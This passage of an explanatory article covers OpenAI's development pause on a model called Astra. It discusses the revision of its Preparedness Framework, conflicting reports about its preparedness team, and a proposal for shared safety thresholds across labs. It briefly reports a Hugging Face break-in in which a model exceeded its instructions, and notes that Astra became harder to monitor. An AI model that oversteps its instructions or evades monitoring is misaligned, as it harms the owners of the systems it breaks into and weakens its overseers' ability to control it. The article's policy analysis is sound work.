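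Freedman also considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, and thought more of its researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. If Freedman is right, part of the pressure to honour the policy came from employees the company could not easily replace. Staff had shown similar power after Altman's dismissal in 2023.

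The favourable reading fits the start of the pause better than its end. A written threshold helped OpenAI recognise a serious situation and respond while there was still doubt. When the company wanted to resume, the policy's only standard was "sufficiently minimize", and the people who judged whether the safeguards met it were the same people who had borne the burden of the delay.

### A new policy and a disputed team

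On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels. The revision makes sense because the policy has no level above Critical, and so no further cybersecurity trigger for models stronger than Astra. The break-in also exposed a failure in how the company ran its tests, which thresholds based on a model's capabilities do not address.

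The timing is still awkward, because OpenAI decided to revise the policy just as its top cybersecurity trigger first became burdensome. But it did at least act on the old policy before it began replacing it. Its publications since then mostly add requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI called full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star", and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

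OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised *Preparedness Framework* by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release but does not replace the policy. Until OpenAI publishes a new text, nobody can check whether the order to halt development is still in the policy.

Reports also conflict about who assesses these risks inside the company. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and later added the company's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all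 report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin updated hers.

Both sides agree that separate people lead the work on separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The arrangement can put someone more expert in charge of each danger, and OpenAI did identify Astra's possible Critical capabilities within about a week of the reported change. But the arrangement could work less well for a danger that falls between subjects. The Hugging Face break-in was partly such a case, since it involved hacking ability, a model exceeding its instructions and weak security around a test.

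### Thresholds for every company

A company that stops alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its own promise to pause. When OpenAI announced its pause, Pachocki instead told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading developers alongside government measures, and promised concrete proposals on pacing.

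Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds that every developer would observe. At each one, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, the area in which Astra had got worse.

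OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to help determine when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. Companies could compare perplexity more easily than their private judgements about "meaningful" help to an attacker, provided they all measured it on the same text and in the same way. But perplexity is only a very indirect measure of danger. A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at breaking into computers, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in what their developers have trained them to do.

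Common thresholds would weaken the commercial argument against stopping, because a rival would have to stop at the same point. They would also make it harder for one company to adjust a threshold to suit its own model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it, so companies could agree to it and still decide for themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra, when their safeguards were good enough.
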